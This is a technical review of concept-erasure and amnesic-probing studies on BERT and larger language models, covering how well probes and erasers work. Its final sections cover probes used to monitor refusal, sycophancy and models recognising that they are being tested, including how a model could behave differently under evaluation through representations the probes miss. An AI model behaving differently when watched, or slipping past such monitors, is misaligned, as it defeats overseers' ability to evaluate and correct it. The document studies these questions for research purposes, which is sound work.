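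## Repeating the BERT experiments with better erasers

In July 2025, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues published the first full set of amnesic probing tests to compare INLP with mean projection (MP) and LEACE. They reused Elazar and colleagues' data splits and tested three of the six original properties: dependency labels, fine-grained part of speech and coarse part of speech. Before any edit, BERT predicted words exactly as accurately as in the original experiments (94.12% in the non-masked setting and 56.98% in the masked one), so differences between the two studies come from the erasers and controls.

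Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries. They argue that this mattered little, because INLP had given no clear results for these properties. That is fair for phrase boundaries. But in the 2021 experiments, removing named-entity labels lowered non-masked accuracy by 11 points, compared with 1.4 for removing random directions, so a test with a better eraser would have been worthwhile.

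### Probing after removal

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues first checked that each eraser worked by training new probes on the edited representations. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Setting and eraser | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 11.44 | 13.22 | 31.76 |
| Non-masked, before removal | 76.77 | 90.04 | 92.44 |
| Non-masked, INLP | 9.73 | 10.79 | 33.91 |
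| Non-masked, MP | 14.33 | 16.66 | 24.06 |
| Non-masked, LEACE | 14.33 | 16.28 | 25.87 |
| Masked, before removal | 72.87 | 77.81 | 84.44 |
| Masked, INLP | 11.07 | 11.51 | 27.50 |
| Masked, MP | 15.44 | 15.94 | 25.70 |
| Masked, LEACE | 16.14 | 16.13 | 25.69 |

(The paper appears to print the masked LEACE figures in reverse order, with coarse part of speech first. The table corrects this.)

All three erasers brought probe accuracy close to the baseline. After MP and LEACE, accuracy for dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech was still about 3 to 5 points above it. Noise from training the probes may explain part of this gap, since accuracy for dependency labels on the unedited representations changed from 76.77% to 74.65% when the researchers repeated the probing. Exact erasure also makes the class means equal, which limits only a probe's loss, so its accuracy can still be slightly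 above the baseline.

A third possibility is that the class means are equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested this in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* by using separate data to fit LEACE, train the probes and score them. LEACE left almost no linearly readable information about gender or profession in BERT's representations of biographies. With HuBERT, a speech model, some information about the erased property was still readable in new data.

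The gap can be far larger when the new data come from another source. Punglia and colleagues used one collection of maths problems to fit a projection based on class means, then applied it to another collection. Retrained probes could still identify a text's language almost perfectly. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used only one collection of sentences, which probably kept the gap smaller.

For coarse part of speech, the scores after MP and LEACE were 6 to 8 points below the baseline of 31.76%, which comes from always guessing the most common tag. The likely cause is the type of probe rather than especially thorough erasure, since a probe with no information could still reach the baseline. Many linear classifiers learn a separate yes-or-no decision for each tag. No tag covers half of all words, so with no information each decision is most accurate if it is always no, and tiny differences then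 determine which tag the probe picks.

### The drop in word prediction

The next table shows how many points of word-prediction accuracy BERT lost after each removal. Each "random" column gives the loss from removing as many random directions as the eraser to its left removes.

| Property | INLP, 2021 | INLP, 2025 | Random | MP | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency, non-masked | 87.07 | 85.38 | 89.45 | 14.63 | 0.14 | 7.30 | 0.41 |
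| Fine part of speech, non-masked | 81.81 | 79.52 | 89.26 | 28.73 | 0.27 | 23.16 | 0.11 |
| Coarse part of speech, non-masked | 32.20 | 21.17 | 3.91 | 7.25 | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.17 |
| Dependency, masked | 52.31 | 40.02 | 47.74 | 12.37 | 0.28 | 8.78 | 0.44 |
| Fine part of speech, masked | 50.97 | 43.04 | 52.31 | 22.78 | 0.29 | 19.38 | 0.40 |
| Coarse part of speech, masked | 23.70 | 23.69 | 2.69 | 8.42 | 0.11 | 6.54 | 0.24 |

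Removing dependency labels with LEACE lowered non-masked accuracy from 94.12% to 86.82%. Removing fine-grained part of speech lowered it to 70.96%, and removing coarse part of speech lowered it to 90.18%. The matching random removals never lowered accuracy by as much as half a point in either setting. All three properties therefore pass the random-direction control with both MP and LEACE.

With INLP, only coarse part of speech passed the control. In the non-masked setting, accuracy fell to 8.74% when INLP removed dependency labels and 14.60% when it removed fine-grained part of speech, but the random removals lowered it further, to 4.67% and 4.86%. Random removals also did more damage in the masked setting. The 2021 finding that fine-grained part of speech passed the control in both settings therefore did not reproduce.

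Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count the dependency result as reproduced because accuracy was extremely low in both studies, whichever directions were removed. But the comparison with the random-removal control changed here too. In the non-masked setting, INLP did more damage than random removal in 2021 but less in 2025.

#### Why INLP failed its control

The failures are weak evidence that BERT doesn't use either property, because the control removed more of the space than INLP did. This happened because INLP's directions overlap, while the control's random directions don't. For fine-grained part of speech in the non-masked setting, INLP removed 617 dimensions and the control removed all but three.

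The original experiments suggest what a fairer control would have shown. In them, removing 585 random directions left an accuracy of 56.47%, and removing 738 left 12.31%. By linear interpolation, removing 617 would leave about 47%, far above INLP's 14.60%. The masked setting needs no interpolation, because removing 675 random directions left 24.69% in 2021, while INLP left 13.94% for fine-grained part of speech and 16.96% for dependency labels and lowered the rank by only 440 and 425. Both properties would very probably have passed a control matched on rank.

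That would not make INLP's result trustworthy, since a learned direction unrelated to the property can still contain more of the information BERT uses than a random direction does. But it does mean that we can learn little about BERT from the reversal between 2021 and 2025. The result reversed because INLP ran for a few more rounds, so the random control removed all the information in the representations, where before it had removed only some.

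#### How much smaller the effects became

In the non-masked setting, LEACE's drop was 9% of INLP's for dependency labels, 29% for fine-grained part of speech and 19% for coarse. In the masked setting, the shares were 22%, 45% and 28%. Most of the damage under INLP was therefore not needed to make these properties unreadable to a linear probe. The KL divergence was also smaller. For dependency labels in the non-masked setting, it was 7.97 after INLP, 0.89 after MP and 0.34 after LEACE.

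LEACE moves representations further than its random control does, and this mismatch matters most for coarse part of speech, where the effect is smallest (a 3.94-point drop). To move a representation about as far as LEACE did, the control would have to remove roughly 75 random directions instead of 12, after correcting the cosines, which appear to be swapped. But removing even 133 random directions caused a drop of only 1.4 points in the original experiments, so the effect would probably remain with a stricter control.

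MP did about twice as much damage to word prediction as LEACE for dependency labels in the non-masked setting, and nearly twice as much for coarse part of speech. Both methods remove the same directions, so the extra damage must come largely from the form of MP's edit. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe the two methods as highly comparable and recommend trying MP first because it is simpler, but a researcher who used only MP would overestimate how much BERT depends on these properties.

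### What changed in the picture of BERT

The new experiments supported the broadest conclusion from 2021, that removing any of the three properties hurts word prediction more than removing random directions. But the order of the properties changed. In 2021, removing dependency labels with INLP caused the largest drop in both settings. With MP and LEACE, removing fine-grained part of speech caused the largest drop in every case, and with LEACE that drop was two to three times as large as the one for dependency labels.

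Under INLP, the size of the drop followed the number of directions removed, so ranking the properties by their drops was meaningless. MP and LEACE nominally remove 45 directions for fine-grained part of speech and 41 for dependency labels, and this small difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 11 to 16 points under LEACE. Coarse part of speech is harder to rank because removing it takes only 12 directions.

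Each fine-grained part-of-speech tag normally belongs to one coarse tag, as singular and plural nouns both belong to "noun". The mean of a coarse class is a weighted average of the means of its fine classes, so making all the fine means equal makes the coarse means equal too. Erasing the fine tags should therefore erase the coarse ones as well. In the non-masked setting, erasing the fine tags with LEACE caused a drop of 23.16 points, compared with 3.94 for the coarse tags. This suggests that most of the larger drop comes from distinctions within a coarse class, such as number or tense. BERT's output layer may still identify the word as a verb but no longer distinguish "walk" from "walked".

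The better erasers also make the two settings easier to compare, because MP and LEACE remove the same nominal number of directions in both. LEACE reduced accuracy by a larger share of its original value when the word was hidden than when it was visible: 15% against 8% for dependency labels, 34% against 25% for fine-grained part of speech, and 11% against 4% for coarse-grained part of speech. One would expect this if BERT relies on grammar to narrow down a missing word but can often reproduce a visible one without it.

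The 2025 study cannot settle whether a probe's accuracy reflects a property's importance. The three properties rank in the same order by how far the probes beat their baselines as by accuracy lost under LEACE (fine part of speech, dependency, coarse part of speech), but two rankings of three properties would match by chance one time in six. Ranking by raw probe accuracy instead puts coarse part of speech first.

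#### Which words suffer

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also reported how removing coarse part of speech affected each type of word. Their percentages are consistent with very small samples. The second column below gives the smallest number of words that could produce the percentages in each row. Together with one word tagged "other", these add up to 334 words, of which BERT predicted 57% correctly before removal. That accuracy matches the masked setting, although the paper presents the breakdown among its non-masked results.

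| Part of speech | Words | Accuracy before | Points lost, INLP | Points lost, MP | Points lost, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 34 | 88.24 | 79.41 | 67.65 | 67.65 |
| Conjunction | 5 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 100.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Particle | 9 | 100.00 | 44.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adposition | 23 | 56.52 | 21.74 | 0.00 | −8.70 |
| Punctuation | 47 | 74.47 | 31.91 | 2.13 | 4.26 |
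| Adverb | 11 | 54.55 | 18.18 | 0.00 | 18.18 |
| Noun | 117 | 53.85 | 16.24 | 5.13 | −0.85 |
| Verb | 52 | 42.31 | 9.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjective | 24 | 16.67 | 0.00 | −4.17 | 0.00 |
| Numeral | 9 | 22.22 | −11.11 | 0.00 | −11.11 |

Function words as a group still had the largest loss, but the loss is much more concentrated than it looked in 2021. If the samples were this small, BERT made a net 27 fewer correct predictions after LEACE, 23 of them on determiners and three on conjunctions. After INLP, it made 81 fewer, including 19 on nouns and 15 on punctuation marks.

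The results change most clearly for adpositions. In the original breakdown, BERT lost about half of its correct predictions for them. Here INLP had roughly the same effect, losing five out of 13, but MP lost none and LEACE gained two. The earlier loss may therefore have come from INLP and not from the removal of part of speech. The samples for pronouns and conjunctions are too small to support any conclusion, since a single word changes the figures by 50 and 20 points respectively.

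### Restoring the labels

The table gives word-prediction accuracy after the restored-label control in both studies.

| Property | INLP, 2021 | INLP, 2025 | MP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency, non-masked | 73.78 | 87.06 | 96.75 | 96.58 |
| Fine part of speech, non-masked | 92.68 | 92.23 | 96.81 | 96.83 |
| Coarse part of speech, non-masked | 97.26 | 96.56 | 96.80 | 96.79 |
| Dependency, masked | 20.46 | 61.95 | 64.72 | 64.41 |
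| Fine part of speech, masked | 59.51 | 63.97 | 66.95 | 66.80 |
| Coarse part of speech, masked | 66.49 | 64.63 | 65.09 | 64.78 |

After MP and LEACE, non-masked accuracy returned to just under 97% for every property, close to the 97% or 98% that BERT can reach when the labels are added to intact representations. After INLP, accuracy was about 10 points lower than after the other erasers for dependency labels and 4.6 points lower for fine-grained part of speech, so INLP had destroyed information that neither the labels nor retraining could replace.

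After retraining, MP and LEACE were within 0.31 points of each other in all six cases, even though MP had done clearly more damage beforehand. This is expected from Holstege and colleagues' proof about retrained layers. MP's extra damage was a problem for BERT's frozen output layer, and retraining repaired it.

Retraining can hide INLP's damage in the same way. For coarse part of speech in the non-masked setting, INLP recovered to 96.56%, nearly level with the other two erasers, and so passed the control. But its drop before retraining was 21 points, compared with 4 for LEACE. A test that used only INLP would have passed both controls and still attributed the whole drop to the removal of part of speech.

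Neither the original study nor the 2025 one reports retraining the output layer after the label information was erased. MP and LEACE leave more than 700 dimensions, and when the word is visible, a retrained layer might recover much of the lost accuracy from those alone.

### Single runs, one model

The published results come from a single run of each experiment on a laptop, where one restored-label test took 8 to 12 hours. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that they repeated some of the runs, mainly with INLP, and got similar results. Relying on a single run is less of a weakness for MP and LEACE, because neither involves random training and the same data always produce the same projection. However, the probes, random directions and retrained output layers vary between runs. With about 47,000 test tokens, sampling error in word-prediction accuracy should be around 0.2 points, much smaller than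 any of the drops.

A more important limitation is that the tests cover only English text, three overlapping kinds of grammatical label, and the last layer of one model. They show that the choice of eraser can change an effect by a factor of two to twelve, but they don't show whether the same properties matter in other models.

### Removing part of speech from a single layer

*LEACE* contains an earlier, smaller replication that covers the layers below the top. The researchers used the same version of BERT in the non-masked setting and 18 coarse part-of-speech tags. They erased the tags from one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers, and measured the drop in word-prediction accuracy and the rise in BERT's training loss.

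LEACE lowered the rank of the representations by 17, one less than the number of tags. INLP lowered it by 360 over 20 rounds, yet a probe could still beat the majority baseline. With LEACE, accuracy changed only slightly up to layer 8 and dropped most at layer 11, whereas with INLP it dropped most at layer 6. The paper concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

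The new results can't be compared directly with the one from 2021, because the two studies plotted different quantities. Elazar and colleagues plotted the difference between the damage from INLP and the damage from a random control that removed as many directions. *LEACE* reports the damage itself, next to a single baseline that removed only 18 random directions. In 2021 the effect of coarse part of speech also peaked at layer 11, but this doesn't necessarily confirm the new LEACE result or contradict the new INLP one.

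Suppose, for example, that INLP lowers performance by 60 points at layer 6 and 50 at layer 11, while removing equally many random directions lowers it by 40 points at layer 6 and 10 at layer 11. The same edits then have their largest effect at layer 6 if we measure the raw drop, but at layer 11 if we subtract the drop from the random control, which leaves 20 points at layer 6 and 40 at layer 11.

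The 2021 study also differed in using 12 tags and in stopping INLP based on the probe's accuracy, so the number of rounds could vary by layer. The replication always ran 20 rounds. Its INLP curve therefore reflects both heavy damage to the representations and incomplete removal of part-of-speech information, and its peak at layer 6 is poor evidence about where BERT uses part of speech.

The LEACE peak is better evidence because LEACE removes so few directions, but it may partly reflect how well later layers rebuild the property after an early removal. In the 2021 recovery tests, later layers rebuilt the property much less well after removals above layer 7, close to layer 8, where the damage from LEACE stops being mild. Removing the property from every layer, as in the experiments on larger language models, prevents this rebuilding.

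### Related work since 2025

No study appears to have repeated the word-prediction tests on these three properties since mid-2025. The closest is *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which applied LEACE to single layers of BERT-base but removed other properties, including negation and sentiment. It measured how much closer the representations of two sentences that differ only in the removed property move after the erasure.

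| Property | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sentiment | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.068 |

Random removals gave averages between −0.007 and 0.001. The effects are again larger in the upper layers, but this pattern is only loosely comparable with the part-of-speech results. The distance between two representations can shrink without changing the model's output. The paper treats a positive score as a sign that the erased direction carried information relevant to the model's behaviour, but showing this would need a separate test of behaviour.

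Newer erasers have been tested on concepts other than part of speech. Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE on sycophancy, gender and safety in language models. It is therefore unknown whether nonlinear removal would enlarge the effects measured in BERT with LEACE. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still uses the older form of the method, defining amnesic probing as a projection onto the nullspace of a trained probe, which is a single round of INLP.

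## Erasure tests on large language models and safety probes

When an eraser removes a property from one layer of BERT, later layers can rebuild it from neighbouring words. To prevent this, *LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer, and applied it to language models with up to 30 billion parameters. Other researchers have run removal tests on narrower properties, including some that matter for safety, such as whether a statement is true.

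### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing fits a separate LEACE eraser for each layer, working from the first layer to the last:

1. Collect the representations that enter the first layer and fit an eraser on them.

2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited representations through the layer.

3. Fit the next eraser on the output, apply it, and continue in the same way to the top.

Erasers fitted on the intact model may fail when applied together, because an edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Suppose two classes differ along (1, 1) at the second layer of the intact model. After an edit at the first layer, the second layer rebuilds part of the property, but the classes now differ by (1, 0). An eraser that projects out (1, 1) turns this difference into (0.5, −0.5), which a linear probe can still read. An eraser fitted on the edited model would project out (1, 0) and leave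 no difference.

Saving each layer's representations for the next step of the sequence required up to 500 gigabytes of storage in the experiments. Recomputing them from the start avoids this, but the computing time then grows with the square of the number of layers.

INLP damages each layer too much for this procedure. According to *LEACE*, applying it to several layers turns a model's output into gibberish, so Elazar and colleagues had to edit one layer at a time.

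### Part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia

The researchers scrubbed part of speech from three sizes of Meta's LLaMA and four of EleutherAI's Pythia. These models predict the next token from the ones before it. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. The researchers fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens and tested on another 4 million.

The comparison method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), projects out the directions that covary with the property but doesn't adjust for correlations among the representation's dimensions. In the full-rank form used here, it removes the same directions as mean projection. The random control removed a subspace of the same rank at every layer, using a new random subspace for each batch of text.

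The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's probabilities. Lower values are better. A typical four-letter token gets a probability of about 15% at 0.69 bits per byte and about 0.8% at 1.73.

| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
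| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure made almost no difference except in the smallest model, where the same number of directions is a larger share of the space. LEACE did far more damage, and SAL did even more. The paper concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and that a test using SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. SAL's extra damage matches the BERT results, where mean projection damaged a frozen model more than LEACE did.

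The last column shows the score of a predictor that uses how common each token is but ignores the context. Three of the Pythia models did worse than this after LEACE, and all seven models did worse after SAL. Losing information can't fully explain these scores, since a predictor with no information about the context could still use token frequencies. The frozen layers probably processed the edited representations incorrectly and made confident wrong predictions, which this measure penalises heavily.

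Even the scores below the frequency baseline are hard to attribute to part of speech alone. If a model lost only its information about the next word's part of speech, it would treat all 18 tags used in the BERT replication as equally likely but keep the same relative probabilities for words within each tag. Its loss would rise by at most log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits per token, which is roughly 1.0 bit per byte if tokens average four bytes. After LEACE, the loss rose by about that much for LLaMA 7B and by more for the other six models, up to 2.9 bits per byte.

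Some of the excess may come from real use of the property, because a model also needs the part of speech of earlier words to work out the structure of a sentence. The rest would come from damage to the frozen model. A restored-label control with retraining could help separate the two, but the study used only the random control. Its results are good evidence that these models use information in the erased directions, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much they rely on part of speech.

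*LEACE* itself calls for tests on much narrower properties, with measures of behaviour that show whether the model changes in the expected way.

### One gender direction in GPT-2

Gender is a narrower property, and the choice between "he" and "she" is an obvious behavioural test for it. An informal experiment removed a single gender direction halfway through a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The direction came either from an ordinary linear classifier, which amounts to one round of INLP, or from RLACE.

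Removing the classifier's direction lowered the accuracy of a new gender probe only from 95% to 90% and barely changed the model's output. Removing the RLACE direction lowered accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. The two directions were only partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Someone who ran only the first test could have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 doesn't use gender at that layer.

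One explanation is that many different boundaries separate the classes almost perfectly, so a few borderline examples determine which one the classifier finds. Another is that gender has many connotations and the model stores it in several places. The first explanation fits the result better, since removing one well-chosen direction was enough to make linear probes fail. It also matches Haghighatkhah and colleagues' account of why INLP's first direction is often a poor one to remove. RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, but INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification.

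There is little behavioural evidence. For one prompt about a person named Ezra, GPT-2 used "he" in all three completions before the RLACE edit and in two of three afterwards. The contrast between the methods also appeared for left-wing and right-wing politics. In the smaller GPT-Neo-125M, RLACE found a direction with extremely large values, and removing it harmed the model's output on every topic. Prompts unrelated to gender revealed this problem. The random-direction control would not, because a random direction would rarely have such large values.

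### Erasing intermediate results in small models

Jiang compared removing single directions with removing whole subspaces in small networks trained to track a changing state. On two tasks, the parity of a string of bits and the combined effect of a series of reorderings, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions that INLP found eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension eliminated at most 3.9%.

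In one training run, however, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 51.4% accuracy on parity, where chance is 50%, but the network lost no accuracy. The network may have used a nonlinear trace of parity or recomputed parity from other positions.

A third task, counting how deeply brackets are nested, shows why the number of removed directions matters. INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in a 128-dimensional space before probes fell to chance. Removing 100 random directions was enough to eliminate 31% to 64% of the accuracy, so Jiang also compared every network after removing 32 directions. With 32 removed, INLP had eliminated 83% of the transformer's accuracy and random removal only 4%. Comparing at a fixed number avoids the problem in the original BERT tables, where INLP removed a different share of the space for each property.

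Jiang removed 256 of 768 directions from two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity. Pythia-160M lost 71% of its accuracy above chance and Mamba-130M lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random directions were removed. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs on the pretrained models, so Jiang describes these losses as a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure.

That is right only if INLP removed nothing else the models needed. Parity has two values, so removing one well-chosen direction would have been enough for linear guarding. Removing the other 255 could have destroyed a lot of other information. When Jiang removed single directions, the controls were matched on variance as well as number, and removing them lowered performance by at most 0.4%. The random subspaces were matched to INLP's only on the number of dimensions.

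#### Memorised answers

*Reason to Rote* used INLP to test whether a model still reasons when it could recall an answer. The researchers trained small models on invented facts, such as "Drew is Adam's mentor" and "Drew has a crush on Helen". The models then had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires finding Drew first. Some training questions had wrong answers, which the models could learn only by memorising them.

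The researchers removed the identity of the person in the middle (here, Drew) from one layer at a time and measured the probability of the trained answer. Removal substantially reduced the probability of memorised answers, especially at layer 2, even though a model that memorised a wrong answer directly from the question would not need this person. As expected, it harmed correct answers on new questions more, because the model can't find those without the person in the middle.

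The controls removed much less than INLP did. One removed a single random direction, and the other removed the average representation of the people in the middle. With 20 possible people, each INLP round can remove up to 20 directions, so three rounds can remove up to 60 of the model's 256 dimensions. Removing a random subspace of that size removes about 23% of a representation's squared length on average, compared with 0.4% for one random direction. The study therefore supports the claim that memorised answers depend on something in the removed subspace more firmly than the claim that they depend on the person's identity.

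### Truth and correctness

Several studies have erased information about truth or correctness from language models but tested only whether probes could still detect it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) removed information about whether a model's answer was correct, using either RLACE or 32 rounds of INLP. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

| Model | Before removal | After RLACE | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
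| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |

The paper takes the RLACE results to confirm that the removed subspace is necessary for detecting correctness. This holds for linear probes, but the results don't show that the models use the subspace to produce their answers.

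*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) acknowledges the same limit, since its models generated no responses after the erasure. It did include a control that removed random directions, matched on rank. In its two reported comparisons, removing one direction with LEACE lowered the balanced accuracy of new probes to 0.663 and 0.730, and removing 20 directions with INLP lowered it to 0.669 and 0.752. The random removals left it between 0.891 and 0.927. The LEACE scores are still well above the chance level of 0.5 because LEACE's guarantee doesn't extend to new data.

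A model may also represent several kinds of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics in Llama 3.3 70B. When they erased one kind with LEACE, probes for that kind fell to chance, but probes trained and tested on any other kind remained perfectly accurate. Some of these probes also transferred to certain other kinds of statement but failed on the rest. Therefore, if erasing factual truth left a model's behaviour unchanged, the model could still be using another kind of truth.

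Ying and colleagues also used INLP in two stages, first removing directions that predict truth in every kind of statement and then finding directions that predict it in only one kind. They acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasure and use it to find many perpendicular directions. Their main erasure experiments have no random-direction control, and their behavioural test adds directions instead of removing them.

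The same caution applies to probes trained without labels. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* discusses contrast-consistent search, which uses only unlabelled representations to look for a classifier that answers yes-no questions correctly. If a new probe can still recover the answers after researchers remove that classifier's direction, this doesn't show that the model stores truth redundantly, because the direction may have been a poor one to remove.

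#### Removing truth and watching the answers

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says that it does not test whether models use the truth directions its probes find. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes such a test. The researchers ask a model whether short statements are true, remove a candidate truth direction from its representations of the true statements, and check whether the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

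A switch to "No" is a more specific prediction than a drop in accuracy, but a model that has lost its information about truth should be undecided. If true statements have a value of 3 along the direction and false ones a value of 1, setting the value to 0 makes a true statement look more false than the false ones. The edit then replaces the property instead of removing it. LEACE would set the value to the average, which is 2 if both kinds are equally common.

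Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They gave it prompts containing falsehoods and collected 25 cases in which it repeated the falsehood although its middle layers still contained a trace of the correct answer. A truth probe trained on 640 other prompts reached 77% accuracy at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction while the model wrote its answer restored none of the 25 correct answers.

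They then removed a different direction, the one corresponding to the word for the false answer, across a band of later layers. This restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction, or the correct answer's direction did not restore it in any case. Davide and Collovà conclude that a property can be linearly decodable without controlling what the model writes.

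The conclusion is correct in general, but the truth probe's result only weakly supports it. If Minerva used a truth signal, it would need that signal to answer correctly, so removing it should not be expected to restore correct answers. A better test would check whether the removal makes the model get facts wrong that it normally gets right. The edit also removed only one probe direction, which may have left truth readable elsewhere. The evidence about the false answer's word is stronger because it has three controls, though it concerns the use of a particular word rather than the use of truth.

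### Refusal, sycophancy and other behaviours

A safety probe is a linear probe that monitors a model for a behaviour such as refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An informal proposal from 2026 adds a removal test for such probes, which projects the probe's direction out at every token and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The proposal describes this as a check of whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour.

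The underlying experiments compared two ways of finding the direction, the difference between class means and logistic regression.

| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
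| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 training checkpoints |

For Mistral, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.49, so it didn't detect refusal, and its failure is not evidence about use either way. In the other failures, the probes detected the behaviour well.

The proposal attributes the problem to unrelated features, such as formality or sentence length, that happen to differ between the classes. It therefore computes a second version of the mean difference after removing the direction in which representations vary most within each class. The check uses the original version if the two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, and the second version otherwise. It accepts the chosen direction only if removing it changes the behaviour the expected way and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

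For refusal in Gemma 2, the cosine was 0.54, and using the corrected direction changed the 3-point rise to a 17-point fall. Across 22 cases, the check correctly identified all 17 directions that affected the behaviour and flagged the other five. But the 0.80 threshold came from the same 22 cases, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the check would work on new ones.

Removing the corrected direction also conflicts with the theory of linear guarding, because it doesn't make the class means equal. Removing the full mean difference does, at least on the fitting data. Since the two directions have a cosine of 0.54, about 84% of the original distance between the means remains, and a new probe could use it to detect refusal. The 17-point fall therefore shows that the corrected direction affects refusal, but not that Gemma 2 depends on the property the probe detects. Refitting a probe after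 removal would show whether that property is still detectable.

#### Controls in two recent removal tests

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a fitted direction at every layer to test whether it was necessary for a type of response the study calls a derail. It used 100 prompts, fitting the direction on one half and testing it on the other, then swapping the halves. Derails fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in the first test and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the second. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23.

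The swap is a useful check that the result doesn't depend on one split of the data. The random direction had the same length as the fitted one, but that does not make the edits the same size, because a projection depends only on where a direction points. Removing the fitted direction changed the wording of every response, so it may have disturbed the model more broadly than the control did.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used a different kind of control in a study of models that give up correct answers. It first put each model's direction through a validation step. It then removed the directions that passed, at three points in every layer. As a control, it also removed one failed direction from the model it came from. If removing the failed direction had also changed the behaviour, the edit would probably have been disturbing the models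 in some general way.

Removal could also change the model's first answer, so the study compared only questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the edit. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because the five conversations about each question were not independent.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in six open-weight models. At the best layer, every probe had an AUROC above 0.7. The probes' scores were only weakly related to whether a model mentioned being tested, with absolute rank correlations below 0.19. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.86.

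Both studies tested for a causal role by adding a direction to the representations. The second also added matched random vectors, which had no such effects. These experiments show that adding the direction can change behaviour, but not that the models depend on the direction in normal use. An amnesic test would erase the distinction between tests and ordinary use from the representations, refit the probes, and check whether the models still behaved differently in the two situations.

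*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) warns that even if a probe fails after erasure, a model may still behave differently during tests by using representations the researchers did not examine, or by reading the information in a way their probe cannot. The same limit applies to *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which uses LEACE to erase information about whether content is political. It describes prediction after LEACE as no better than chance, but that holds only for linear classifiers.
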